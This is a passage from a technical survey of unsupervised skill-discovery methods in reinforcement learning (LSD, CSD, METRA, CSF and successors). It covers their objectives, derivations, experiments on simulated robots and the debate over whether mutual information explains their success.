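The last term averages to a constant because the labels come from a fixed distribution. The first term, Δ·z, grows as the displacement gets longer and lines up with the label, while the middle term penalises length. The sum of these two terms is largest when Δ equals z, so lengthening the displacement beyond the length of the label lowers the score.

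LSD drops the penalty and keeps Δ·z. This would achieve nothing by itself, since φ could multiply its outputs by a million while the agent barely moved. LSD therefore adds a Lipschitz constraint, which stops φ from stretching distances:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

It takes two steps to get from here to a longer journey. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so Δ·z ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖z‖. The constraint then limits ‖Δ‖ to the distance between the two states, which gives

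Δ·z ≤ ‖z‖ ‖s_T − s₀‖

With a label of length 1, an agent can score 10 only by ending at least 10 units from where it started.

The skills must also differ. If every label led to the same final state, Δ would be the same each time and the average score would be Δ·E[z], which is zero because LSD uses labels that average to zero.

During training, the policy receives part of the score at every step:

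r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Δ·z. LSD therefore gives frequent rewards, as DIAYN does, but the total depends only on the first and last states, as in VIC. A shared passage does not lower the skills' average reward, because positive rewards under some labels cancel negative ones under others, whereas under DIAYN each step in such a passage lowers the score.

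### Two skills on a line

Suppose an agent starts at zero on a line and has two skills, with labels +1 and −1. It moves right under the first skill and the same distance left under the second. The table gives the highest score possible over all choices of φ, omitting the constant.

| Distance each skill moves | VIC's objective | VIC's objective with the constraint | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
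| 1 metre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 metres | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Under VIC's objective, moving one centimetre, one metre or ten metres can earn the same reward, because φ can multiply the first distance by 100 and divide the last by 10. Adding the constraint alone rules out the multiplication, so the agent has to move a metre, but the penalty on length means it gains nothing by going further. Of the three objectives, only LSD's keeps rewarding extra distance.

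An experiment on the ant supports this. Park and colleagues added the constraint to DIAYN, whose reward for continuous labels has the same squared form, and the ant still made no large movements. LSD combines the constraint with an unnormalised dot product and the difference between successive states, and coverage fell drastically when they left out any of the three.

When the labels come from a list, the usual label for the third of 16 skills is a row of 16 numbers with a one in third place and zeros elsewhere. These labels don't average to zero, so under LSD an agent could run 20 metres in the same direction for every label and still score up to 5 on average. LSD replaces the zeros with −1/15, which brings the average to zero and removes this reward.

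### What LSD learned

In the ant experiments, LSD's skills left the starting point in almost every direction, and the humanoid learned to walk or run in many directions. Park and colleagues then trained controllers to steer each robot to one goal or through several, and LSD earned the highest reward on all four tasks. LSD can also pursue a goal g without a trained controller, by repeatedly choosing a label that points from φ(s) towards φ(g). This rule did best on the ant's course of several goals.

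With continuous labels, nearly all the skills were forms of locomotion. The network φ mostly tracked the robot's horizontal position, where the state can change most. Its output had almost no correlation with the angles of the ant's leg joints, which swing back and forth as the ant walks. Raising the label from two dimensions to as many as five produced more locomotion skills, and some labels sent the ant in the same direction. The rotations and flips came from discrete labels. Continuous LSD also ignores the length of the label, so the label can't be used to specify a shorter distance.

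LSD depends on the scale used to measure the state. Changing a position from metres to kilometres leaves mutual information the same, but makes a ten-metre run count as 0.01 instead of 10. How Park and colleagues rescaled the state dimensions therefore helped determine which movements counted as large.

### CSD and objects that are hard to move

Rewarding straight-line distance can encourage the wrong movement. For example, a robot arm beside a loose object can change its state a great deal by waving about without touching the object. In experiments by Park, Lee and colleagues, both DIAYN and LSD moved the arm this way when they received the full state. LSD had moved objects in its original paper, but there its reward depended only on the object's state.

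Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) keeps LSD's reward and changes the distance in the constraint. It trains a model to predict the next state under the current skills, as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). The distance between successive states is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

When the dimensions vary independently, this divides the difference between the actual and predicted change in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the standard deviation is one centimetre for the gripper's next position and one millimetre for the object's. An unexpected movement of one centimetre then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. Once the skills can push the object and its standard deviation rises to five millimetres, the same movement counts as 4, and the agent gains more from moving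 something it hasn't yet learned to control.

This quantity need not behave like an ordinary distance and can, for instance, differ between the outward and return trips. Park and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter, because limiting φ by any non-negative function has the same effect as limiting it by a proper distance that never exceeds that function.

Only CSD learned to push the object around in all three robot-arm environments. Without being told which part of the state mattered, it did about as well as the best earlier method when that method was given only the object's position. Rescaling LSD's state dimensions, whether in advance or during training, did not produce the same result.

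A harder test used a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Each method learned 16 skills over 40,000 episodes, and a task counted as learned if at least one of 50 later runs completed it.

| Method | Kitchen tasks learned out of 13 |
|---|---|
| CSD | 10 |
| DIAYN | 4 |
| LSD | 2 |
| DADS | 0 |

LSD did worse than DIAYN here, so rewarding distance is no improvement when the distance measure favours the wrong things. CSD's measure changed during training as intended. The distance for moving a sliding cabinet door was large at first and shrank once the agent could move it. The agent then went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

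CSD also covered the most ground on the ant and the half cheetah. In the same experiments, DIAYN and DADS learned only poses on both robots after 200,000 episodes, a tenth of the training used in the LSD paper. This weakens the idea that half cheetah skills become static only after very long training.

CSD is biased towards large changes, so it may miss skills that involve slow movement. Park and colleagues also didn't test it on images.

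### METRA and the Wasserstein dependency measure

Images don't give the positions of a robot or an object as separate numbers. The number of pixels that differ between two images is also a poor measure of how far the robot has moved, because moving an arm can change many pixels while crossing a floor of nearly uniform colour can change few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore measures the distance between two states by the minimum number of time steps needed to get from one to the other.

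They start from the Wasserstein dependency measure that Ozair and colleagues proposed in place of mutual information:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

Here p(s,z) is the distribution of states and labels that occur together, and p(s)p(z) is the distribution after shuffling the labels at random. W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves.

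Suppose there are two equally likely skills, one ending D metres to the right of the start and the other D metres to the left. Shuffling the labels puts half of the probability mass on the wrong side for its label. If mass can move between states but not between labels, that half has to move 2D metres, so the Wasserstein dependency measure equals D. The mutual information, however, is one bit for any D above zero.

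Finding the cheapest way to move sand is hard with many dimensions, but there is an equivalent problem that a neural network can tackle. It is to find a function f(s,z) that gives the highest possible scores to pairs that occur together, compared with shuffled pairs:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of E_{p(s,z)}[f(s,z)] − E_{p(s)p(z)}[f(s,z)]

The function must obey a Lipschitz constraint, or it could raise the difference without limit by scaling up its scores. METRA simplifies the problem by setting f(s,z) = φ(s)·z, using only the final state and choosing labels that average to zero. The second average then vanishes, and what remains is

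E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z]

This is LSD's objective, so LSD, which began as a modified version of VIC's bound, also approximates the Wasserstein dependency measure, using straight-line distance between states. The derivation explains why LSD's labels must average to zero. Zheng and colleagues later reinterpreted METRA through mutual information, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

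### Distance in steps

METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This distance depends on what the agent can do in its environment, and is the same whether the agent observes joint angles or images.

Calculating this distance for every pair of states would be impractical, but METRA doesn't need to. It only requires that φ change by at most 1 in a single step:

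‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

If one step changes φ by at most 1, then k steps change it by at most k. So limiting single steps is enough to keep the change in φ between any two states within their temporal distance.

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the label has length 1. An ant that takes 10 steps to reach a pose and then holds it can earn a total reward of at most 10. An ant that runs the whole time, to a place it could not have reached sooner, can earn up to 200. An ant that walks slowly to a place it could have reached in 50 steps earns at most 50, so METRA rewards speed as well as distance.

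Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a label, runs the policy for an episode and stores the transitions. It does this for several episodes.
2. The network φ takes training steps that increase (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z on stored transitions, minus a penalty for changing by more than 1 in a single step.
3. The weight of the penalty rises when φ breaks the limit and falls when φ stays well within it.
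4. Soft actor-critic trains the policy with (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z as its reward.

Because the latent space has few dimensions, φ has to leave out most of the state. Park and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of METRA, φ keeps the directions in which states are most spread out in time. On the ant, and on a humanoid that received only images, a two-dimensional φ learned to track horizontal position. A larger latent space generally led to more varied skills.

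### METRA against eleven methods

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 methods on five simulated robots. The ant and half cheetah received ordinary state measurements, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen robot received 64-by-64-pixel images. The floors under the quadruped and humanoid had a colour gradient so that the agent could work out its position. Park and colleagues ran some methods in only some environments. DADS, for example, needed too much computation with images because it has to predict the whole next frame.

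Four of the methods compared with METRA were for skill discovery: DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD. METRA covered more than these four in most environments and was the only one of all 12 methods to learn varied locomotion from images. With LSD, the ant and half cheetah travelled well, but the method failed when learning from images. CIC left large areas unexplored despite its exploration bonus.

Six other methods, including ICM, RND and APS, relied on exploration. Park and colleagues scored these by every square the agent entered during training, which favours methods that keep moving on to new places. The six methods still failed to cover the ant's surroundings fully, and videos showed mostly chaotic movement. The ant's state has 29 dimensions, and an agent that seeks novelty can keep finding it in new combinations of joint angles without travelling.

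The evidence against exploration methods is less controlled than the comparison among skill-discovery methods, which all used the same code. The exploration methods used different code, and some used a different kind of learning algorithm, so Park and colleagues compared them by running time. Exploration methods also did reasonably well in the kitchen environment.

The eleventh method compared with METRA, LEXA, explores and trains a policy to reach given goals. Choosing labels as LSD does, METRA came closer to the goals or completed more tasks in all five environments. Controllers trained to choose among METRA's skills also performed best or nearly best on five further tasks, so its advantage extends beyond coverage.

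### Where a reward for distance falls short

METRA still learns some static skills. When its labels came from a list, it learned backflips and a held pose as well as locomotion. The objective allows this because holding a pose can still earn some reward, though less than running. The half cheetah learned 16 skills but can travel only forwards or backwards, so some labels may have to correspond to other differences that φ can represent.

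Time can also be a misleading measure of distance, because a trip may take longer in one direction than the other. For example, dropping off a ledge may take five steps and climbing back a hundred. The latent space has a single distance for both directions, so METRA has to use the smaller number and treats the two places as close. Park and colleagues expect this to matter in environments where many actions are hard to reverse. METRA's simplified objective also favours behaviour that moves in a straight line through the latent space, which may limit variety.

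Choosing a distance is in some ways like choosing the discriminator's input. Ozair and colleagues describe the choice of distance as a way to build in prior beliefs about the task. The x-y prior specifies which dimensions matter, whereas temporal distance favours whatever takes longest to change. Temporal distance requires less knowledge of the robot, but the changes it favours may not be useful.

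### Guiding the outward push

An agent rewarded for going far has no reason to avoid danger or to move the way a person would want. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a half cheetah that learned to roll in all directions. Yang's method, FoG, uses a large pretrained model to score how well each state fits a person's intentions, then weights the reward by that score. With FoG, the half cheetah learned to move without rolling or flipping, and other agents learned to avoid hazardous areas.

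*COLLIE* multiplies METRA's reward by a weight w(s) between 0 and 2, based on a small number of human judgements. People label short stretches of behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and the weight depends on how close the state is, in the latent space, to the nearest example of each kind. A state that coincides with a bad example and lies 3 units from the nearest neutral and good ones has a weight of about 0.14. If it instead coincides with a good example and lies 3 units from the others, the weight is about 1.86, so the same step earns nearly 14 times as much reward. Because the weight is never negative, COLLIE makes hazardous areas unrewarding but doesn't penalise progress through them.

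*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) learns from people's preferences and reports that giving one of its settings a negative value can produce skills contrary to those preferences. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* instead uses human labels that describe a behaviour's meaning.

Other successors change how the agent moves. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) adds a reward that is highest when each step in the latent space matches the label exactly:

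r = 1 / (1 + σ‖φ(s′) − φ(s) − z‖²)

The constant σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the mismatch grows. The reward favors slow movement when the label is short and fast movement when it is long, a distinction LSD and METRA cannot express. The method also splits the robot's state into parts, using METRA for position, which can keep changing indefinitely, and DIAYN for bounded quantities such as heading.

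*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* builds rotational symmetry into METRA's objective, so learning to run east also teaches the agent to run north. Its method covered more ground than METRA on the ant and on a quadruped with image observations. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) keeps the task reward and uses DIAYN or METRA to help a robot explore while it learns the task.

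METRA gives no reward for a repeated movement that ends where it began. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) arranges states around a circle in the latent space and rewards the agent for going round it in a chosen number of steps. The method can be combined with METRA, so that one part of the label sets the direction and another sets the rhythm.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* returns to DIAYN's reward. On a humanoid with 69 controls, METRA made the arms, legs and head move independently and arbitrarily, and DIAYN did no better. Adding the humanoid's position or a clock to the state did not solve the problem of repeated movements, because the latent space then mostly tracked the added quantity. The paper's method, RGSD, begins with 20 recorded human motions and trains the discriminator to give every frame of a motion the same label. It then trains the policy to imitate these motions and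 find variations on them. From one recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep in several directions.

Since every frame of a motion has the same label, freezing in one frame could earn as much per step as performing the whole motion. RGSD's imitation training prevents this by ending the episode when the body strays too far from the recording. If a humanoid stands still while the recorded person keeps walking, the episode soon ends and the humanoid earns no more reward.

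## The dispute over whether mutual information is at fault

Agents trained with METRA travel much further than agents trained with DIAYN, and researchers disagree about why. Park and colleagues, who designed METRA, blame mutual information because it does not measure how far apart the skills are. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a co-author of that paper.

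If Park and colleagues are right, an agent that maximises mutual information will always need an additional incentive to travel. Static skills may instead come from how earlier methods estimated and rewarded mutual information, if Zheng and colleagues are right.

Zheng and colleagues analyse METRA's network φ and its policy separately and reach different conclusions about them.

### METRA's representation as a contrastive bound

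Write Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the change in the latent space over a single step. Zheng and colleagues compare METRA's objective for φ, a large Δ·z with a penalty on steps longer than 1, with a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and a transition:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[log E[exp(Δ·z′)]]

The first term, which also appears in METRA, is large when transitions match the labels that produced them. The inner average in the second term runs over random labels z′. This term lowers the score of a transition that would also match other labels. The bound is contrastive, like the training objective for CIC's discriminator.

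METRA never compares a transition with random labels, but its penalty on long steps has almost the same effect. Suppose the labels have length 1 and point evenly in all directions of a d-dimensional space. Random labels then oppose a transition as often as they match it, so the result depends only on the length of Δ. For short steps,

log E[exp(Δ·z′)] ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (2d)

and METRA's penalty also depends on ‖Δ‖². With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. The approximation fails for long steps. At length 10, the exact value is about 7.9 and the approximation gives 25.

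Zheng and colleagues tested this on an ant they had trained with METRA. The exact term rose almost linearly with ‖Δ‖², with a slope of 0.231 compared with the predicted 0.25. The directions of Δ were spread evenly around a circle, which is typical of contrastive learning. When they replaced only METRA's training objective for φ with the contrastive bound, the ant covered as much ground as before, which is the most direct evidence for their reading.

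The mathematical match is looser than the experimental one. It holds when the penalty has a weight of 1/(2d), but METRA adjusts the weight during training. Zheng and colleagues also argue that METRA limits only the average squared length of a step, not the length of every step. In their trained ant, this average was 0.988 and the individual values were spread out. But METRA's published algorithm lets a short step offset a long one by at most 0.001. Zheng and colleagues leave this cap out of their analysis because it is so small, although a small cap brings the penalty closer to a limit on every step.

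### The term that METRA's reward leaves out

DIAYN and its relatives use one bound for two purposes: to train the discriminator and to reward the policy. If METRA did the same with the contrastive bound, the reward for a step would be

r = Δ·z − log E[exp(Δ·z′)]

METRA's actual reward is just Δ·z. It omits the logarithm, which Zheng and colleagues call the anti-exploration term. The logarithm is zero when Δ is zero and positive otherwise, so subtracting it penalizes movement in any direction in the latent space.

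The following values are for labels with two dimensions.

| Step in the latent space | METRA's reward, Δ·z | Anti-exploration term | Reward from the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 unit in the label's direction | 1 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| 10 units in the label's direction | 10 | −7.94 | 2.06 |
| 1 unit sideways | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1 unit backwards | −1 | −0.24 | −1.24 |

An ant that is still learning to walk sways a lot. METRA's reward doesn't penalize swaying, because a step to one side and a step back cancel out. The full bound gives the two steps a total penalty of 0.47, but gives no penalty for standing still. It also gives little extra reward for long steps, since going ten times as far in the right direction earns less than three times as much.

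Standing still is not necessarily the best policy under the full bound, since an ant that took 200 well-directed steps of one unit would still earn about 153, compared with 200 under METRA's reward. If the term stops an ant from travelling, it may do so by discouraging the clumsy movements the ant makes before it learns to walk.

### The information-bottleneck reading

Zheng and colleagues also offer an interpretation of the reward that remains once the term is gone. An information bottleneck is a way of compressing data that keeps whatever helps to predict a chosen target and discards the rest. They derive METRA's reward as an approximate lower bound on

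I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;Δ)

The first quantity is how much a transition reveals about the label. The second is how much Δ reveals about the exact transition, and subtracting it favours a simple Δ. For example, an ant running north has its legs in different positions at every step, but Δ could be one unit in the label's direction every time. Someone who saw only Δ could then work out the label but not the positions of the legs.

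This is better taken as an intuition than as an exact result. When Δ varies continuously and φ adds no noise, the second quantity is infinite, so the derivation has to use a finite estimate of it. The derivation also relies on the approximation for short steps.

Even on this reading, the policy does not simply maximise mutual information, because its objective subtracts a term from the mutual information. Zheng and colleagues accept this. Their paper concludes that maximising mutual information alone may not be enough to produce diverse skills, and a slide from their conference talk reads "Maximizing MI is not enough". The project page for *Can a MISL Fly?* goes further than the paper and describes METRA as a method that maximises mutual information. That description fits the training of φ much better than it fits the policy's reward.

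### Contrastive successor features

To test their account, Zheng and colleagues built a method called contrastive successor features (CSF), which differs from METRA in two main ways:

- It trains φ on the contrastive bound, with no separate constraint on the length of a step.
- It learns successor features, which predict the total future change in φ as a vector. The dot product of this vector with the label gives the expected total reward.

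The policy's reward is Δ·z, as in METRA. CSF removes three settings that METRA needs and adds one, a coefficient that multiplies the contrast with random labels when training φ. Zheng and colleagues set it to 5.

They compared CSF with METRA and four other methods, including DIAYN, on six simulated robots, with ten runs of each. CSF's coverage was roughly the same as METRA's on four robots, much better on Robobin (a robot arm that pushes objects), and worse on the image-based quadruped.

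They also gave the agents goals to reach without further training and measured how much of each episode an agent spent at its goal. This is stricter than counting arrivals, because an agent that overshoots its goal scores badly. CSF did better than METRA on the ant and somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen robot. When trained controllers chose among the skills, CSF outperformed METRA on an ant task with several goals but did worse on a quadruped task with one.

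Both methods depend on the number of dimensions in the label, CSF more than METRA. Zheng and colleagues chose this number separately for each robot. On the humanoid, CSF used eight dimensions and METRA used two. Neither method worked reliably in MiniHack, a game of rooms and corridors whose layout changes between episodes.

CSF's results are strong evidence that φ can be learned without METRA's Wasserstein derivation or explicit constraint. But they can't show that mutual information makes the policy travel, because CSF and METRA reward the policy in the same way.

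### What happened when CSF was changed

Experiments that changed one part of CSF at a time are more informative about the policy. All of them used the ant and measured how much ground it covered.

When Zheng and colleagues put the anti-exploration term back into the reward, CSF failed to discover skills. This result best supports Park and colleagues, because the restored reward follows directly from the bound on mutual information.

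Changing the formula that compares a transition with a label was just as damaging. CSF uses the inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. Zheng and colleagues tried three alternatives: a single network that takes both states at once, a Gaussian form based on squared distance, and a Laplacian form based on absolute differences. They describe the effect on performance as catastrophic.

The earlier experiments with static poses explain why the single network fails. Suppose each of 16 skills holds its own pose. A network that receives both states can identify the skill from the pose, and the true mutual information is 4 bits. But φ(s′) − φ(s) is zero when nothing changes, so the inner product is zero too. The contrastive bound is therefore zero, which is valid but 4 bits below the true value.

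CSF can therefore avoid static skills because its bound leaves out the information that a fixed pose carries about the skill. The x-y prior has a similar effect, but CSF doesn't need anyone to specify which dimensions matter. Zheng and colleagues suggest that measuring the information in changes of state encourages coverage. The pose example shows that measuring the information in a pair of states isn't enough, because the formula also has to ignore whatever stays the same.

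The Gaussian form shows how two formulas can share a bound and still produce different rewards. If it scores a transition by −½‖Δ − z‖², then for labels of length 1 this equals

Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½

The last two terms are the same for every label, so they cancel in an ordinary contrastive bound, which has a coefficient of 1. They don't cancel in a reward that leaves out the contrast with random labels, so the policy loses reward for long steps, as it does under the Gaussian discriminator often used for DIAYN's continuous labels.

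Zheng and colleagues also varied the coefficient, running each of five values five times. Values of 2, 5 and 10 increased coverage, while 1 and 0.5 reduced it. Any value above 1 still gives a valid lower bound on mutual information, because the term it multiplies can only lower the score, but the bound is looser than necessary. The agent therefore covered more ground when φ was trained on a worse estimate of mutual information.

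A likely reason is that the coefficient limits how large φ can make a step. Suppose Δ points in the label's direction. With a coefficient of 1, the score keeps rising as Δ gets longer, so φ can represent a tiny physical movement as a huge one. With a coefficient of 5 and two dimensions, the score is highest when Δ has a length of about 0.41. An agent then has to keep moving for many steps to reach a large total, much as it does under METRA's constraint.

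### What each side can still claim

Park and colleagues can argue that every part of CSF that penalises standing still comes from outside mutual information. The inner product ignores poses, the coefficient limits the size of a step, and the reward leaves out part of the bound. Better estimates of mutual information would not add such a penalty, since static and far-reaching skills can have exactly the same mutual information. The exact optima that Viteri and colleagues calculated for DIAYN's objective also support this argument.

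Zheng and colleagues can claim that their method, CSF, performs about as well as METRA without a Wasserstein distance or any explicit measure of the distance between states. METRA's derivation isn't exact either. Park and colleagues constrain φ and the labels separately, which they acknowledge is not equivalent to the constraint in the original Wasserstein problem, and they then simplify the constraint on the labels further. It seems fair to count CSF as mutual information skill learning if METRA, with these approximations, counts as maximising a Wasserstein distance.

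Both claims can be true because φ and the policy are trained on different objectives. Maximising a bound on mutual information can produce a good φ, which a policy can then use to travel far, but CSF and METRA do not reward the policy with that bound. The ant experiment is the only direct comparison of the two rewards here, and it does not establish that the full bound must fail on every robot or with every form of discriminator.

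### How later papers describe the two methods

Later papers haven't settled on one description of METRA. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* presents it as a method based on temporal distance and credits Zheng and colleagues with linking its representation to contrastive learning, but doesn't say which explanation is right.

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) groups METRA and CSF together as "metric-aware" methods, though Zheng and colleagues classify CSF differently. Yet the paper also describes part of its own method, GenDa, as preserving diversity under the mutual-information objective. In both METRA and CSF, φ changes during training, so the labels stored with old episodes no longer describe the directions those episodes took. GenDa replaces each old label with the direction that the current φ assigns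 to the episode.

With this relabelling, φ could map every episode to nearly the same direction and still match the new labels. GenDa prevents this with a contrastive term that pushes the directions apart. Contrast is therefore useful for training φ, even though the policy's reward leaves it out. In tests with four runs per method, GenDa had the best coverage in every environment, and it learned meaningful skills on a simulated dog and fish where METRA and CSF did not.

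Other recent papers keep the original division. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* separates methods that maximise mutual information from those that maximise distance, and Yang places METRA in the second group. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* uses a contrastive reward for distinguishable skills but says this reward isn't enough to ensure exploration, so it adds a bonus for varied states.

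Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), again including Eysenbach, develop the mutual-information account further in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove under certain assumptions that CSF's φ recovers the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale. They attribute this to diverse skills together with the inner product, and note that estimating mutual information is generally not enough to learn a useful representation.

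Their proof explains how φ can be accurate, but not why the agent moves. It assumes that the skills are already diverse and that every step changes the true state by a distance of exactly 1, which rules out static skills. In their ant experiments, a small fixed set of labels led to lower coverage and a less accurate φ than drawing new labels throughout training.

Reizinger and colleagues also criticise bonuses for random actions, which Eysenbach and colleagues had expected to push skills apart. A policy that acts completely at random ignores its skill label, so its behaviour can't be used to identify the skill. This shows only that complete randomness fails. Smaller amounts can still help, and CSF's own training adjusts the amount automatically.

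*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) treats the discriminator as a way of learning representations in its own right. In its analysis, an ideal representation keeps exactly the information about the state that helps to predict the skill. For an agent with static skills, that would be the pose, so a representation can be ideal in this sense without helping the agent to travel.

The policy's reward remains the less settled part of the dispute. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) builds on CSF but takes its reward from the skill classifier, so the expected total reward over an episode is a lower bound on mutual information. It keeps a form of the inner product and credits it with producing sustained behaviour that fills the available space.

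## Whether information objectives push an agent to extend its reach

METRA and CSF both reward the policy with something other than a bound on mutual information, so their success leaves open whether mutual information alone would make an agent travel. The argument that it would goes roughly like this:

1. To raise the mutual information, an agent needs more states that a discriminator can tell apart.
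2. The supply of distinguishable states near the starting point runs out.
3. Training then rewards the agent for finding distant ones.

The CIC paper uses similar reasoning to call for larger sets of skills. The argument works for some agents, but each step depends on a condition that many skill-discovery methods don't meet.

### More information needs more distinguishable states

More information does require more distinguishable outcomes, since each extra bit doubles the number needed. But an agent benefits from more outcomes only while its objective can still rise, and both a fixed list of labels and the usual reward for continuous labels cap the objective. The need for more outcomes therefore gives the agent a reason to travel only if there are more labels than distinguishable outcomes near the start.

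### Nearby states run out

An agent that occupies a single point on a grid quickly runs out of distinct positions nearby. If it can move in four directions or stay where it is, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps on an open grid (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*). If each skill has its own cell, 50 skills require a reach of 5 steps from the start, and 1,000 skills require 22.

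A legged robot can also hold different poses. Two recognisable positions for each of the ant's eight leg joints give 256 poses, and three positions give 3⁸, or 6,561, which is about 12.7 bits. A point on a grid would have to travel up to 57 steps to reach as many cells. Fifty skills would use less than one per cent of the poses. The ant would topple out of some of them, but even if it could hold only one in twenty, the remaining 328 would be more than double the 128 labels that Strouse and colleagues used in Four Rooms. With a discriminator that reads whole trajectories, the number is larger still, because holding one pose and then another gives about 43 million combinations.

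With unlimited labels, the ant could also gain by walking, because it could take each pose in many positions. If it could take any pose in any of the 61 cells within five steps, it would have about 400,000 distinguishable states, and the maximum information would rise by 5.9 bits. But each further step adds less. Extending the range from 10 steps to 11 adds 0.26 bits, and from 100 to 101 adds 0.03. Even the first few steps, which add the most, require the ant to walk, while it can reach a new pose just by bending a joint.

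### Training rewards the agent for finding distant states

Once no nearby states are left, the best set of skills must include skills that reach distant states, but the agent still has to discover them during training. In Four Rooms, there were more labels than reachable cells and no poses to exploit, yet agents without an exploration bonus barely left the first room.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) attributes a similar failure to the start of training, when the skills overlap, so the discriminator has little to learn from and the policy gets little reward for separating them.

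The paper's remedy is itself a lower bound on mutual information, and it does reward expansion. It replaces arbitrary labels with goals, which for the ant are positions on the floor. The objective is

H(Z) + E[log q(z|s₀, sₙ)]

where z is the goal, s₀ is the first state and sₙ is the last. Instead of training a discriminator, the method sets q to a normal distribution of fixed width, centred on the place where the agent ended up. The first term grows with the size of the region that the goals come from, and the second falls when the agent misses its goals. Training alternates between practising goals in and around the current region and adjusting the region to fit what the agent can reliably reach.

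For example, suppose the goals lie evenly along a 10-metre line and the normal distribution has a standard deviation of one metre. Doubling the line's length adds 0.69 nats if the agent can reach the new goals as accurately as the old ones. If it can't get past the old ends of the line, the misses subtract about 2.08 nats, which is more than the gain, so it is better to leave the line at 10 metres. The agent therefore has a reason to extend its range, but only as fast as it becomes able to reach the new goals accurately.

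This bound avoids both problems that let static skills score well. The set of goals has no fixed size, and the labels are in metres, so no network can represent a one-centimetre movement as a long one.

The method also stacks several levels of control, each of which chooses goals for the level below. With four levels, the ant's skills covered an area more than 100 times larger than in earlier work. But the method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions and assumes goals are spread evenly over a simple region. Its designers also chose floor position as the goal, which ruled out poses much as the x-y prior did.

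### What an exact optimiser would learn

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, set aside the difficulties of training and asked which skills exactly maximise mutual information. They allowed any number of policies, of any kind, each run with any probability, whereas DIAYN has a fixed number of equally likely labels.

They describe each policy by its state occupancy, the share of time that it spends in each state:

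ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The sum runs over time steps t, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. In an environment with three states, an occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. An agent can achieve any mixture of two achievable occupancies, so the achievable points form a solid shape with flat sides. Its corners, or vertices, are the achievable occupancies that are not mixtures of others. Each vertex is the best possible occupancy for some reward that depends only on the state.

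Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills:

I(S;Z) = E[D(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))]

Every skill in an optimal set lies at a vertex. If one didn't, the optimiser could replace it with the vertices it is a mixture of, which would keep the average the same and make the skills easier to tell apart. All the skills in use also have the same divergence from the average, and no achievable policy has a larger one.

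This condition limits the number of different skills. In an environment with |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 free variables, and the shared divergence adds one more. Each skill adds an equation that these variables must satisfy, so in general there can be at most |S| different skills, and adding more labels only produces duplicates. There may be fewer than |S|, and Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine give an example with three states and two skills. There can be as many as |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be about a million vertices but at most ten different skills, so the skills can leave out nearly all the policies that some reward would favour.

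The average occupancy of the skills is more useful than this suggests. Suppose that someone picks the worst possible reward after the agent has finished practising, and the agent then adapts its occupancy from ρ to ρ*. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine add the reward the agent still misses to D(ρ* ‖ ρ), the distance its occupancy has to shift. They prove that the average occupancy of the information-maximising skills is the starting point that minimises this sum in the worst case. But they assume an idealised adaptation that changes the occupancy directly, as if the agent already knew how every adjustment to its behaviour would affect where it spends its time. The proof leaves out data collection and the policy's parameters.

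The same mathematics provides some of the best support for the idea that information objectives push an agent to extend its reach. If the skills never visited some reachable state, a policy that did visit it would have an infinite divergence from their average. But at the optimum, no achievable policy has a larger divergence from that average than the skills do, and theirs is finite in an environment with finitely many states. An exact optimiser with a free choice of skills must therefore visit every reachable state at least occasionally.

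### Why staying put can be a vertex

If an agent can stay in its starting state, a policy that does so spends all its time there. No mixture of other occupancies can match that, so the policy's occupancy is a vertex of the set of achievable occupancies. Policies at the vertices are highly recognisable, but they need not travel far.

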